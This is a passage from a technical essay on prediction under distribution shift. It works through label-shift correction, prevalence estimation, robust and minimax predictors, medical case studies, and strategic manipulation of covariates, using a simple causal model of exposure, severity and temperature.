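If the two error rates differ, moving the threshold until they are equal lowers the worst-case error. At a threshold of 1.2, for example, the classifier misses 21% of the sick and flags 12% of the healthy. The worst case is then an error of 21%, which occurs if everyone is sick, and lowering the threshold reduces it.

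The least favourable prevalence is 50% here because the score distributions of the two groups are mirror images. With other distributions, it is the prevalence at which the best classifier has equal error rates. If a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, the minimax rule equalises the average harm in the two groups instead of their error rates. For example, if a missed case does five times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.47, where the classifier misses 6% of the sick and flags 32% of the healthy.

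### What the guarantee costs

If prevalence stays at 10%, the minimax classifier makes 159 errors per 1,000 people instead of 70. It misses only 16 sick people but flags 143 healthy ones, so only 37% of the people it flags are sick. By error rate alone, it is worse than declaring everybody healthy, which would be wrong 10% of the time. Its error rate is lower than the other classifier's only when prevalence exceeds 27%.

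A different criterion is to minimise the largest gap between a classifier's error rate and the best achievable one at the same prevalence. If prevalence can take any value, this gives the same rule. The gap is largest at 0% or 100% prevalence, where the best achievable error rate is zero, so the largest gap is again the larger of m and f.

Medical outcomes rarely have a prevalence that could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and a hospital usually knows or can find out something about the true value.

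### Correcting for a known prevalence

If the new prevalence q′ is known, the analyst can fix the old classifier without retraining it. By Bayes' rule, only the prior odds of disease have changed, so

new odds = old odds × [q′/(1 − q′)] / [q/(1 − q)].

When prevalence goes from 10% to 90%, the factor is 9 divided by 1/9, or 81. For a patient with a score of 1.5, the probability of disease rises from 23% to 96%. On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant, ln 81 = 4.39, to every patient's prediction, so it changes the score at which the hospital should act but not the ranking of patients.

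With several classes, the correction multiplies each predicted probability by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its old frequency, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is exact under label shift if the original probabilities were right. At 90% prevalence, it lowers the error rate in the example from 49% to 7%.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports on a competition to detect early cancer of the oesophagus. It reviews work that identifies three tasks in which prevalence matters: recalibrating the probabilities, choosing the decision rule and assessing performance. Hospitals can easily overlook its effect on assessing performance. In the example, 74% of the patients flagged at a threshold of 2.10 are sick when prevalence is 10%, and this share would change with prevalence even if the classifier stayed the same.

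### Estimating the prevalence without diagnoses

A hospital may have test scores for its new patients long before it has confirmed diagnoses. Under label shift, it can estimate the disease's prevalence from those scores without waiting for the diagnoses. Lipton and colleagues do this with a confusion matrix, which records how often a classifier predicts each class for each true class.

The classifier with threshold 2.10 flags 46.1% of the sick and 1.8% of the healthy, and both rates carry over to the new patients. Suppose it flags 41.6% of them. The new prevalence q′ then solves

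0.416 = 0.461·q′ + 0.018·(1 − q′),

which gives q′ = 0.398/0.443 = 0.90. The raw share of flagged patients, 41.6%, would have been far too low.

Lipton and colleagues write the same calculation in terms of weights, one for each class, equal to the new class frequency divided by the old. The training data provide the four joint frequencies of prediction and disease, and the new patients provide the right-hand sides:

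- flagged: 0.0461·w(sick) + 0.0161·w(healthy) = 0.4164
- not flagged: 0.0539·w(sick) + 0.8839·w(healthy) = 0.5836

The solution is w(sick) = 9 and w(healthy) = 0.11. One can then retrain the classifier, counting each sick training patient nine times and each healthy one as one ninth of a patient.

The method needs three assumptions: label shift, some training examples of every class that occurs among the new patients, and an invertible confusion matrix. With two classes that both occur in training, the matrix is invertible exactly when the classifier flags different shares of sick and healthy people, which is the first case's condition that the class means differ. The classifier need not be accurate or well calibrated.

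It does need to be informative if the estimate is to be precise. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the squared error of the weights is at most a constant times

(1/σ²)·(‖w‖²·ln n / n + k·ln m / m),

where n is the number of labelled training cases, m the number of new patients, k the number of classes and σ the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. A value of σ near zero means that the classifier can barely tell some classes apart. In the example with 100 new patients, the estimate of 90% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, even if the error rates are known exactly. With the threshold at 1 instead, the standard error is about 6 points. The better threshold for estimating prevalence is thus not the one with the fewest errors in training. This agrees with the authors' advice to choose the predictor with the largest σ, which is 0.08 at threshold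 1 and 0.045 at 2.10.

Sampling error can also produce impossible estimates of prevalence. If prevalence is close to zero and by chance only 1% of new patients have high enough scores, the equation gives a prevalence of −2%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero. They also suggest testing for a shift before correcting for one, because an unnecessary correction can make a good classifier worse.

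An older method, published by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker in 2002, uses the predicted probabilities themselves instead of yes-or-no answers. As *The dashboard says “perfect”*, an audit of systems that detect network intrusions, sets it out, the method alternates between two steps:

1. Correct every new patient's probability of disease with the current estimate of prevalence, starting from the training prevalence.
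2. Average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate of prevalence.

In the example with a true prevalence of 90% and a very large number of new patients, the estimate goes from 10% to 43%, then to 69% and 80%, and converges to 90%. The procedure is an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which moves the estimate towards the prevalence that makes the new scores most likely. It needs the original probabilities to be right, whereas the confusion-matrix method needs only correct error rates.

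In 2013, Kun Zhang and others proposed a third method, which chooses class weights so that the reweighted training covariates match the new ones as closely as possible. It uses a kernel to compare whole distributions and not just averages. Lipton and colleagues could run it on at most about 8,000 handwritten digits, because the computing time grows with the cube of the sample size. In their tests, its error also fell more slowly than the confusion-matrix method's as the sample size grew. But they created the shifts in these tests by resampling images, so label shift was certain to hold.

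If prevalence keeps changing, an estimate that requires a large batch of patients will be out of date. Wu and colleagues give the example of telling influenza from hay fever, whose relative frequency depends on the season. They derive an unbiased estimate of the prevalence from each prediction. In the example above, a flagged patient contributes an estimate of 2.22 and an unflagged one −0.04. Neither is a possible prevalence, but at a true prevalence of 90% they average to 0.90. The algorithm adjusts the class weights slightly after each patient. If the error is a convex function of the weights, the algorithm's average error over T patients exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. In their experiments on photographs and on the subject categories of research papers, the algorithms matched or beat the best fixed classifier.

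### Protection within a limited range

A hospital that doesn't know the new prevalence and has no new patients to estimate it from can still put limits on it. Suppose prevalence was 10% in training and could now be anywhere from 5% to 30%. The minimax classifier for this range uses a threshold of 1.42, which is the best threshold for a prevalence of 30%. It misses 28% of the sick and flags 8% of the healthy, so its error rate rises with prevalence and peaks at 13.9% when prevalence is 30%. No classifier has a lower error rate at that prevalence, so none has a lower worst-case error rate over the range.

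At the training prevalence of 10%, this classifier has an error rate of 9.8%, compared with 7.0% for the original and 15.9% for the fully protected one. Limiting the range therefore avoids about two thirds of the accuracy loss from full protection. If the range is wrong and prevalence reaches 90%, the classifier's error rate is 26%.

*Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to photographs in a thousand classes. The range includes every class distribution within a radius r of the training one, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence measuring how far apart they are. For a disease with 10% prevalence in the training data, a radius of 0.1 would allow prevalence to rise to a little over 25%.

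Training alternates between updating the network and updating an adversary. The network learns from examples weighted by the adversary's current class distribution. The adversary then moves weight towards the classes with the highest losses, and a penalty pulls the distribution back if it has gone beyond the radius. An infinite radius gives the fully protected classifier.

The experiments used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and a standard network whose error rate averages about 24% but reaches 80% on some classes. After training, the researchers looked for the class distribution within a given distance on which each network did worst. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced this worst-case error by about 2.5 percentage points on validation images and about 8 points on training images. A radius of 0.1 worked best, and larger ones made training unstable. An existing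 method for full protection either hardly differed from ordinary training or failed to train.

These gains are modest compared with those in the two-class example because reweighting is less certain to work here. With one score and two groups, moving a threshold trades one kind of error for the other at a known rate. When a network fails on 80% of the images in some class, weighting them more heavily helps only if the network can learn to recognise them, and it may be unable to. Zhang and colleagues also report that the gap between training and validation performance widened as the radius increased, and that the radius set in training did not match the range over which the network was robust.

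### When some covariates cause the disease

All these methods assume that p(x | y) is stable for every covariate they use. In the three-variable model, the assumption holds for temperature (X2) but not for exposure (X1), which causes severity. In training, exposure and severity have covariance 1 and severity has variance 2, so patients with severity y have an average exposure of y/2. If a new variant raises every patient's severity by a, that average becomes (y − a)/2. With a = 3, the average exposure among patients with severity 4 falls from 2 to 0.5, because the variant now accounts for part of their severity.

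Suppose the hospital applies the label-shift correction to both covariates anyway. To give the correction its best chance, assume that the hospital knows the new distribution of severity exactly, which is normal with mean a and variance 2, and that all noise is normal.

1. In training, severity given both covariates is normal with mean (X1 + X2)/2 and variance 1/2.
2. The correction multiplies this density by the ratio of the new severity density to the old, which is proportional to exp(a·y/2).
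3. Multiplying a normal density of variance v by exp(c·y) moves its mean by c·v, here by a/4.

The corrected prediction is (X1 + X2)/2 + a/4. The right prediction is (X1 + X2)/2 + a/2, so the correction adds only half of what it should. The corrected prediction has a mean squared error of 1/2 + a²/16. Once a exceeds 2.83, this is worse than using the temperature itself as the prediction, which requires no knowledge of the new severity distribution.

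The correction is also wrong if severity rises because exposure rises. If the mean of X1 rises by s, the average of X1 and X2 is still the right prediction. But the hospital sees the same new distribution of severity as in the previous case, with s in place of a, so it still adds s/4. The table shows both cases for a rise of 3.

| Mean squared error when mean severity rises by 3 | Because Y's equation changed | Because exposure rose |
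|---|---|---|
| (X1 + X2)/2, uncorrected | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| Label-shift correction on X1 and X2 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Label-shift correction on X2 alone | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The correction on both covariates is halfway between the two right answers, so it is wrong by the same amount each time. Correcting a predictor that uses a disease's causes requires knowing why the disease has become more or less common or severe, as well as how common or severe it now is. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point about predicting an effect from its cause when the distribution of the effect has changed. They list the required assumption as "not clear", because one must first decide whether the distribution of the cause or the mechanism has changed.

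Restricting the correction to temperature avoids the problem. The prediction is then (2/3)·X2 + a/3, and its error stays at the training value of 2/3 in both cases, because p(x2 | y) is stable whatever raised severity. If every covariate is a cause of the outcome, no covariate is left to correct. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the example of weather forecasting, where it calls the idea of label shift "incoherent" because today's atmospheric conditions produce tomorrow's rain.

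The hospital can still use exposure. Among patients with the same exposure, a change in Y's equation is label shift again, because temperature depends only on severity. The hospital can therefore correct with a separate severity distribution for each level of exposure, which gives the right prediction, (X1 + a + X2)/2.

For a yes-or-no disease, this means using the prevalence in each risk group. Suppose half the patients are at high risk, and prevalence rises from 5% to 25% in the low-risk group and from 15% to 35% in the high-risk group. Overall prevalence then rises from 10% to 30%, so the label-shift correction multiplies every patient's odds of disease by 3.86. This amounts to assuming a prevalence of 17% in the low-risk group, where it is actually 25%, and 41% in the high-risk group, where it is actually 35%.

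The damage is smaller if the change multiplies the odds by the same factor in both groups. With a factor of 5, overall prevalence becomes 34%, and the correction computed from the overall figures multiplies the odds by 4.6. Adding a single constant on the log-odds scale is the right kind of correction here, and the formula only gets the size of the constant slightly wrong. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) instead fits the constant so that the average corrected probability matches the observed prevalence in a small sample of labelled patients. With a large sample, this would recover the factor of 5 exactly, provided the original probabilities were right. However, the hospital must wait for diagnoses, which can take years if the outcome is an event within two years.

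Data without diagnoses can sometimes show that label shift doesn't hold. If the hospital reweights its old patients so that their average severity is a, their average exposure becomes a/2. When the variant is the cause, the new patients' average exposure is still 0, so the two don't match. Lipton and colleagues propose a general version of this check, which compares the reweighted training covariates with the new ones. The check can't detect a failure when the only data are a classifier's yes-or-no answers about one disease. At a threshold of 2.10, for example, any share of flagged patients between 1.8% and 46.1% corresponds to some prevalence, whether or not label shift holds.

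### Evidence from medicine

*Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* (Lu, Li and Evans, 2025) provides an unusually direct test, because the shifts are real. It uses five published datasets from Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Malaysia, in which between 16% and 61% of patients had dengue. Lu, Li and Evans fitted a logistic regression to each dataset, with age, white blood cell count and platelet count as covariates, and then applied each model to the other datasets. This gave 28 combinations, counting the Thai blood samples from two different days as separate datasets.

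Correcting with the true prevalence improved the fit of the predicted probabilities in 20 of the 28 combinations. Estimating the prevalence worked much less well. The confusion-matrix method typically overestimated it, with a median ratio of estimated to true prevalence of 1.28, and several of its estimates fell below 0 or above 1. The median ratio was 1.20 for the method of Saerens and colleagues and 1.02 for averaging the uncorrected probabilities. Lu and colleagues found this last result somewhat surprising, but judged none of the three methods consistently reliable.

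The median ratio of 1.02 is weak evidence that the prevalence estimates are accurate. Each pair of datasets appears in both directions, so a method that always returned the training prevalence would have a median ratio of exactly 1, because its overestimates in one direction would cancel its underestimates in the other.

The data also depart from label shift in ways that should matter according to the theory. Dengue lowers blood counts but doesn't affect age, and two of the datasets contain only children while another contains only adults. Before correcting, Lu and colleagues restricted the test patients to the age range of the training data, which removes the largest differences but not the rest. The Vietnamese study also admitted only patients who had had symptoms for less than 72 hours, while the Philippine study accepted fevers of up to 21 days, so blood counts among dengue patients may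 well have differed too.

Results for medical images are more favourable than for dengue. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) covers 30 classification tasks and finds that ignoring prevalence shifts can seriously harm calibration, decision thresholds and performance estimates. It also finds that prevalence can be estimated accurately and reliably from data, and presents a workflow for adjusting a classifier to a new clinic without new diagnoses. The results may be better partly because an image shows the disease itself, while a dengue model with three covariates, one of them age, has much less information about the disease.

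The correction with a known prevalence also helped in a study of electrocardiograms. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) applied a published model to 45,878 patients at another hospital. The prevalences of eleven heart conditions ranged from 0.6% to 22.4%, but the model's average predicted probability for each condition was between 28% and 42%. The model also overestimated the probabilities on its developers' own test data, so a change in prevalence was not the cause. Its predictions were roughly what we would expect if half the training patients had had each condition.

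The researchers corrected the predictions from a prevalence of 50% to each condition's training prevalence by adding the log-odds of that prevalence. On the developers' test data, the average gap between predicted and observed frequency fell from 25 percentage points to 1.4. At the new hospital, the correction removed most of the gap, but sometimes not all of it. For poor function of the right ventricle, which 5.8% of patients had, the average prediction was still about 11%. Recalibrating on local diagnoses closed this gap. It also fixed predictions that were too extreme or not extreme enough, which adding a constant cannot do. Otabor and colleagues show that the formula works on real predictions, but they tested it mainly on a fault in the model rather than on a disease that had become more common.

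Prevalence estimation can also fail because two clinics use different lists of diagnoses. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examines groups of patients whose records follow different standards, so one standard may omit a subtype that another includes. The estimation and detection methods it tested did not detect the missing class, which had to be identified from each study's documentation.

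In many hospital comparisons, prevalence changes together with the measurements. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses two pairs of medical image collections, one of chest X-rays and one of retinal photographs. The scanner, patient population and prevalence all differ within each pair, so neither pair is a case of pure label shift.

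## Third case: an effect of the outcome is altered and the outcome is not

Suppose the hospital buys new thermometers that read b too high. The equation for temperature becomes X2 = Y + N2 + b, while exposure causes severity as before. The hospital keeps its old predictors, and its staff don't know b. Substituting the new equation gives the four errors:

- The error of X1 is NY, with mean square 1.
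- The error of the average of X1 and X2 is (NY − N2 − b)/2, with mean square 1/2 + b²/4.
- The error of (2/3)·X2 is Y/3 − 2·(N2 + b)/3, with mean square 2/3 + 4b²/9.
- The error of X2 at face value is −N2 − b, with mean square 1 + b².

| Predictor of Y | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 3 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (parent-based) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 25.5 |
| (2/3)·X2 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 4.67 | 45.11 |
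| X2 (inverted-effect) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 101 |

X1 and X2 swap roles relative to the first case, where severity shifted and the thermometers worked properly. The average has the same error in both cases because it weights the two covariates equally.

The average predicts better than the parent-based predictor only when the thermometer's bias b is below √2, or about 1.41. The regression on temperature alone does so only when b is below 0.87. It passes two thirds of the bias on to the prediction, while the average passes on half.

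As in the first case, the hospital could estimate the shift from a batch of new patients, but only if the staff know that severity still depends on exposure as it did in training.

### Shifts of limited size

Thermometers are rarely wrong by much, so a hospital may want to keep using them with less weight. Let b be random and independent of the noise, with a mean square of at most B². The predictor (1 − w)·X1 + w·X2 has the error

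(1 − w)·NY − w·(N2 + b),

so its worst-case risk is (1 − w)² + w²·(1 + B²). By the same calculation as in the first case, the best weight is

w = 1/(2 + B²),

and the risk at this weight is (1 + B²)/(2 + B²).

| Largest root-mean-square shift B | Weight on X2 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 |

If the noise is normal, the argument from the first case also shows that no nonlinear predictor has a lower worst-case risk. The least favourable shift is again normal, here with variance B².

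In the last row, the parent-based predictor is minimax even though no shift breaks the link between severity and temperature. If the staff knew b, they could subtract it and bring the error back to 1/2. The temperature is useless only because b is unknown and could be anything. Kühne and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which requires only that the allowed interventions come arbitrarily close to removing what the altered effects add to the prediction.

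If the hospital underestimates the shift, the weighted average still beats X1 as long as the actual mean-square shift is below 2·(1 + B²). A hospital that plans for B = 1 therefore does better with the weighted average than with exposure alone as long as the root-mean-square shift is below 2. At b = 10, its error is 11.67.

Christiansen and colleagues prove that if a predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than that of the function of the direct causes, the mean squared difference between the predictor and that function is at most four times the variance of Y's noise, under every allowed intervention. In the three-variable model, this limit is 4. The mean squared difference for the weighted average is much smaller, at most 1/(2 + B²).

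### Effects that do worse than a constant

A biased thermometer still responds to severity. Suppose instead that the thermometers break and display random numbers that are unrelated to the patient and have mean 0 and variance 3. The readings then have the same mean and variance as in training, so checking these would not reveal the fault.

The average of X1 and X2 now has the error X1/2 + NY − X2/2, with mean square 1/4 + 1 + 3/4 = 2. This is no better than predicting the same severity for everybody, since the variance of Y is also 2. The regression on temperature has the error Y − (2/3)·X2, with mean square 2 + 4/3 = 3.33, so a hospital with only this regression would make better predictions by ignoring temperature and predicting a constant.

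The table compares this with three other changes to X2. Since severity keeps its distribution, the constant predictor has an error of 2 in every row.

| Change to X2 | X1 | (X1 + X2)/2 | (2/3)·X2 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 3 | 1 | 2.75 | 4.67 | 10 |
| Noise scaled by 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Coefficient −1 instead of 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Unrelated noise of variance 3 | 1 | 2 | 3.33 | 5 |

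The coefficient could reverse if nurses give a strong fever-reducing drug to the sickest patients. The temperature reading is then as informative as before, but the old rules use it in the wrong direction. This harms the average and the regression more than losing the information completely would.

A hospital that records exposure can notice the broken thermometers without knowing anybody's true severity. The correlation between exposure and temperature is 0.58 in training and falls to 0 when the readings become random.

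### Customers who change their covariates

Equipment faults alter covariates by accident, but people sometimes alter them because of the predictor. In the insurance example of Kühne and colleagues, safety features reduce claims, while the colour of the car only correlates with them. Customers can see how the insurer's formula treats both. The researchers call this a prediction-intervention game, in which the insurer first commits to a formula and the customers then change whichever covariates serve their own aims.

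Some invented numbers show what the insurer stands to lose. Suppose half the drivers are reckless, and 80% of reckless drivers have a red car, compared with 20% of careful drivers. Without a safety package, 40% of reckless drivers and 20% of careful ones file a claim each year. The package lowers both figures by 10 percentage points, and half the drivers in each group have it. The insurer doesn't know who is reckless. From its records, it estimates these claim probabilities:

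| | Red car | Other colour | Colour ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety package | 36% | 24% | 30% |
| Safety package | 26% | 14% | 20% |

If the insurer prices on both covariates, the owner of a red car without the package can lower the predicted probability of a claim by 12 points by choosing another colour, but by only 10 points by fitting the package. Changing the colour doesn't affect how anybody drives. Once no customer has a red car, the average predicted probability is 19%, but 25% of customers still file a claim. If premiums match predicted claims, the insurer collects 24% too little.

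If the insurer ignores colour and every customer fits the package to pay less, the formula correctly predicts that 20% of them will file a claim.

The squared error hardly reflects this loss. Pricing on colour lowers the squared error from 0.1850 to 0.1814 while customers choose their cars as before, and raises it to 0.1886 once they all avoid red. Both differences from 0.1850 are 0.0036. But after customers change their choices, the errors all go in the same direction, so they add up to a large shortfall in premiums.

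Kühne and colleagues describe a real case from American credit scoring. An applicant for credit can be an authorised user of somebody else's credit card account, and scoring models have traditionally treated such accounts like the applicant's own. Companies began to sell places on strangers' well-maintained accounts for $1,000 to $2,000. The account's good history improves the applicant's score but doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay. Brevoort, Avery and Canner estimated in 2013 that adding one such account would move 28% of subprime borrowers and 35% of near-prime borrowers into a higher credit category.

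The scoring company FICO announced in 2007 that its next model would exclude these accounts. After warnings that this might break a rule protecting spouses who share an account, FICO gave the accounts less weight instead. Excluding them would have had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy, but would have significantly reduced accuracy for applicants with at most two accounts of their own. An altered covariate can therefore be nearly redundant for most people and still matter for people about whom little else is known.

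Google faced a similar situation when website owners filled an invisible list of keywords with irrelevant terms to attract visitors. It completely stopped using the list to rank pages.

### Which effects remain usable

An effect remains usable if nobody alters it and it isn't downstream of an altered effect. For example, a hospital might stop using a faulty thermometer but keep using the chart onto which a nurse copies its readings. The chart isn't usable either, because every entry includes the shift b even though nobody altered the chart itself.

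*Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (Gamella and Heinze-Deml, 2020) states the rule in terms of the causal graph. A set of covariates is intervention stable if the graph implies that, once these covariates are known, knowing the interventions gives no further information about the outcome. The paper proves that no set containing a descendant of a directly altered child of the outcome is stable. In the example, a high chart entry can come from a severe infection or a faulty thermometer, so what it implies about severity depends on which thermometer the hospital uses.

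The pulse from the first case, X3 = Y + N3 with a noise variance of 4, meets both conditions. Combining it with exposure gives the predictor (4/5)·X1 + (1/5)·X3. Its error is (4/5)·NY − N3/5, and the mean squared error is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 whatever happens to the thermometer.

Kühne and colleagues use the term "stable blanket" for the parents of Y, its usable children, and those children's other parents. If no hidden variable affects two of the observed ones, then in every environment the conditional mean of Y given the stable blanket has the lowest error of any function that doesn't use the altered effects or anything downstream of them.

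The researchers prove that this function is also minimax among functions that may use the altered effects, under two conditions. The possible interventions must include ones that set all the altered children independently of every other variable, and no unaltered child of Y can be downstream of an altered one. The pulse example satisfies the second condition, so 0.8 is the smallest worst-case error if the thermometers can break completely.

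But fever can also raise the pulse. Suppose the equation for the pulse is X3 = Y + X2 + N3. The pulse is now downstream of temperature, so the stable blanket contains only exposure, which gives an error of 1. But X3 − X2 still equals Y + N3, however faulty the temperature is, provided the recorded value is the one that acts on the pulse. The predictor (4/5)·X1 + (1/5)·(X3 − X2) therefore keeps its error of 0.8 under every intervention on X2. Temperature is needed here to interpret the pulse, even though it can't serve as evidence about severity.

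A fever-reducing drug fits this last example because it changes the actual temperature, whereas a thermometer fault changes only the reading, which has no influence on the heart. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for regression, every causal graph with an unaltered child downstream of an altered one permits a model in which the stable blanket is not minimax. Discarding everything downstream of an alteration keeps the prediction rule valid but can lose useful information.

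In a game, a predictor that is at least as good as another in every environment can still have the larger error, because the other player's choice depends on the predictor. In one of the paper's examples, the parent-based predictor has errors of 0.25 and 0.22 in two environments, and the stable blanket has errors of 0.25 and 0. The other player wants the average squared prediction to be small, and so picks the second environment when facing the parent-based predictor and the first when facing the stable blanket. The parent-based predictor therefore has the smaller error, 0.22 against 0.25. The researchers rule out such reversals for an opponent who maximises the predictor's error, and for customers who want a lower or higher prediction and whose costs don't depend on the formula.

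### Simulations and a light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues first simulated an outcome with two causes and two direct effects. A simulated opponent could shift one of the causes and one of the direct effects, and the altered effect had a further effect. In a linear model, the errors of the parent-based predictor and the stable blanket stayed constant as the limit on the shifts increased, and the stable blanket's error was lower. A predictor using all covariates did well against small shifts, but its error rose sharply as the limit increased.

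They repeated the test with a nonlinear model and neural networks trained on 50,000 observations. The exact parent-based predictor would have had an error of 0.16 throughout, but the fitted one got slightly worse as the permitted shifts grew, because the opponent moved the covariates towards values where the network fitted the true function poorly. About 80% of the increase in the stable blanket's error arose instead because the usable effect was less informative at the outcome values the opponent produced. More training data made both of these predictors more stable but didn't help the one using all covariates.

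Their experiment with real data uses a light tunnel, a computer-controlled device with a coloured light source, polarising filters and pairs of infrared and visible-light sensors at three positions. The outcome is whether the first infrared sensor reads above 12,500. The seven covariates are the red, green and blue settings of the source and the readings of the second and third sensor pairs.

The tunnel first measures the outcome. A program then uses the outcome to set the brightness of a small infrared lamp above the third sensor pair and the angle of a filter that affects only that pair. The tunnel takes a second round of readings with these settings. The outcome thus affects the third pair through the lamp and the filter, and the researchers can change how strongly it does so.

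The training data came from three environments with 10,000 observations each. In one, the lamp and filter did not respond to the outcome. In the other two, a positive outcome raised the lamp setting by 20 or 8 units and turned the filter by 50 or 20 degrees. The opponent had 49 lamp and filter settings and chose the one with the lowest average prediction. The researchers took 1,000 observations for each setting, used half to choose the setting and evaluated the predictors on the other half. They also tried limiting the opponent to the settings closest to a reference setting, varying the number up to 24.

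The opponent could substantially lower the average prediction only when the predictor used all seven covariates. When the choice of settings was wide, that predictor also had the largest error. The most accurate predictor used the three colour settings and the second sensor pair. A method that tested all 128 subsets of the covariates for stability and accuracy selected this same set without being given the causal graph.

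The second sensor pair is not an effect of the outcome, but including it gave better predictions than using the colour settings alone. If the sensors shared only the light source, their readings should be independent once the colour settings are known. Statistical tests rejected this independence in most training environments. The researchers suspect a hidden common cause, such as background light. If so, the second pair can indicate the outcome much as colour indicated reckless driving, but the opponent could not alter the second pair.

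The opponent in this experiment was fairly weak. The 24 nearest settings include small reversals of the training pattern, of only 6 units for the lamp and 15 degrees for the filter, while the full list goes up to 35 units and 84 degrees. The result therefore confirms the expected ranking of the predictors but does not show how badly the worst one can perform.

### Rewriting an effect as a covariate with a hidden cause

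Colour in the insurance example shares a hidden cause with claims, while temperature in the three-variable model is an effect of severity. For predicting Y when someone shifts the covariate, this difference doesn't matter. Christiansen and colleagues show why by rewriting the three-variable model:

1. Substitute the equation for Y into the one for X2, which gives X2 = X1 + NY + N2.
2. Replace X1 in this equation by N1, and treat NY as a hidden variable called H.
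3. The model is then X1 = N1, X2 = N1 + H + N2 and Y = X1 + H.

There is no longer an arrow from severity to temperature. The two variables are related because H and exposure enter both equations. The training distribution is the same as before, and shifting temperature by adding b to X2 has the same consequences in both versions.

The rewritten model would be medically wrong because it implies that curing the infection leaves the fever unchanged. Christiansen and colleagues accept this because they use the model only to describe training and test distributions. It has to produce the right distributions under the interventions considered, but its other causal implications may be false. Their theory covers covariates with hidden causes, so it also covers shifted effects, although its equations contain no effects of Y.

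In the rewritten model, Y's equation has a coefficient of 1 on X1 and 0 on X2. Ordinary regression on both covariates gives 1/2 and 1/2, because temperature contains information about H. Regression on X1 alone gives the right coefficient, since H is independent of exposure, but the analyst has to know which covariate to leave out.

Not every intervention on a covariate translates this simply. In the original model, setting exposure to a fixed value i also changes temperature, because exposure affects temperature through severity. In the rewritten model, temperature depends on N1 and not on X1, so getting the same result requires changing both equations, to X1 = i and X2 = i + H + N2. The paper's general results apply to such a joint change only if the set of interventions also contains one that makes the covariates independent of H.

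The theory doesn't cover an intervention on Y. When a new variant raises severity by a, temperature also rises by a. To reproduce this, the rewritten model would need a higher mean for H, because H is the only variable that affects severity and temperature without affecting exposure. But the theory keeps the distribution of H and the equation for Y fixed under every intervention. Its proofs also require the mean square of Y's noise to stay the same, whereas the variant raises it from 1 to 1 + a².

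## Fourth case: the outcome and its effects both change

Suppose a new variant raises severity by a, and in the same winter the hospital buys thermometers that read b too high. The equations become Y = X1 + NY + a and X2 = Y + N2 + b. A predictor with weight w on temperature and 1 − w on exposure then has the error

(1 − w)·(NY + a) − w·(N2 + b).

The shift a adds error to the parent-based predictor (w = 0) and the shift b adds error to the inverted-effect predictor (w = 1), so neither is safe any more. The average of X1 and X2 is off by (a − b)/2, so it predicts well if the shifts are equal and badly if they have opposite signs.

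| Mean squared error | a = 3, b = 3 | a = 3, b = −3 | a and b independent, each 3 or −3 with equal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (parent-based) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| (2/3)·X2 | 1.67 | 9.67 | 5.67 |
| X2 (inverted-effect) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

### Independent shifts

Let a and b be random and independent of each other and of the noise, with mean squares of at most A² and B². At least one of them must also have mean zero, so that the product ab averages to zero. (Two constant shifts are independent in the technical sense, but their product doesn't average to zero.) The worst-case risk of the weighted predictor is then

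(1 − w)²·(1 + A²) + w²·(1 + B²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight and its risk:

w = (1 + A²)/(2 + A² + B²), risk = (1 + A²)(1 + B²)/(2 + A² + B²).

The risk is the reciprocal of 1/(1 + A²) + 1/(1 + B²). This is the usual formula for combining two measurements, since exposure and temperature act as measurements of severity with error variances 1 + A² and 1 + B². With normal noise, no nonlinear predictor does better, because normal shifts with variances A² and B² are again the least favourable.

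Setting A or B to zero gives the formulas for a single shift from the first and third cases. The other limits are new:

- If B is unlimited and A is not, the weight on temperature goes to 0. The parent-based predictor is still minimax, but its worst-case risk is 1 + A² instead of 1.
- If A is unlimited and B is not, the weight on temperature goes to 1. Temperature at face value is minimax, with a worst-case risk of 1 + B².
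- If both are unlimited, the risk is infinite for every predictor.

The parent-based predictor can therefore remain the best choice even when its error is no longer guaranteed to be constant. If A = 3 and the thermometers could be wrong by any amount, the hospital should still predict from exposure alone and expect an error of up to 10.

### Shifts that work against each other

Independence is a strong assumption when both shifts happen in the same hospital. For example, if a new variant makes patients sicker, nurses may give more fever-reducing drugs, lowering the temperature expected at a given severity.

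Without independence, the average of ab can be as low as −AB. The worst-case risk for a weight between 0 and 1 becomes

(1 − w)² + w² + ((1 − w)·A + w·B)².

With A = B = 3, the last term is 9 for every weight w. The sum of the first two terms is smallest at w = 1/2, which gives a risk of 9.5, compared with 5 for independent shifts. The average of X1 and X2 is the best choice in both situations, but here it barely improves on the risk of 10 from using either covariate alone.

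| Limits on the shifts | Independent: weight on X2 | Independent: risk | Any relation: weight on X2 | Any relation: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| A = 3, B = 1 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 1 | 2 |
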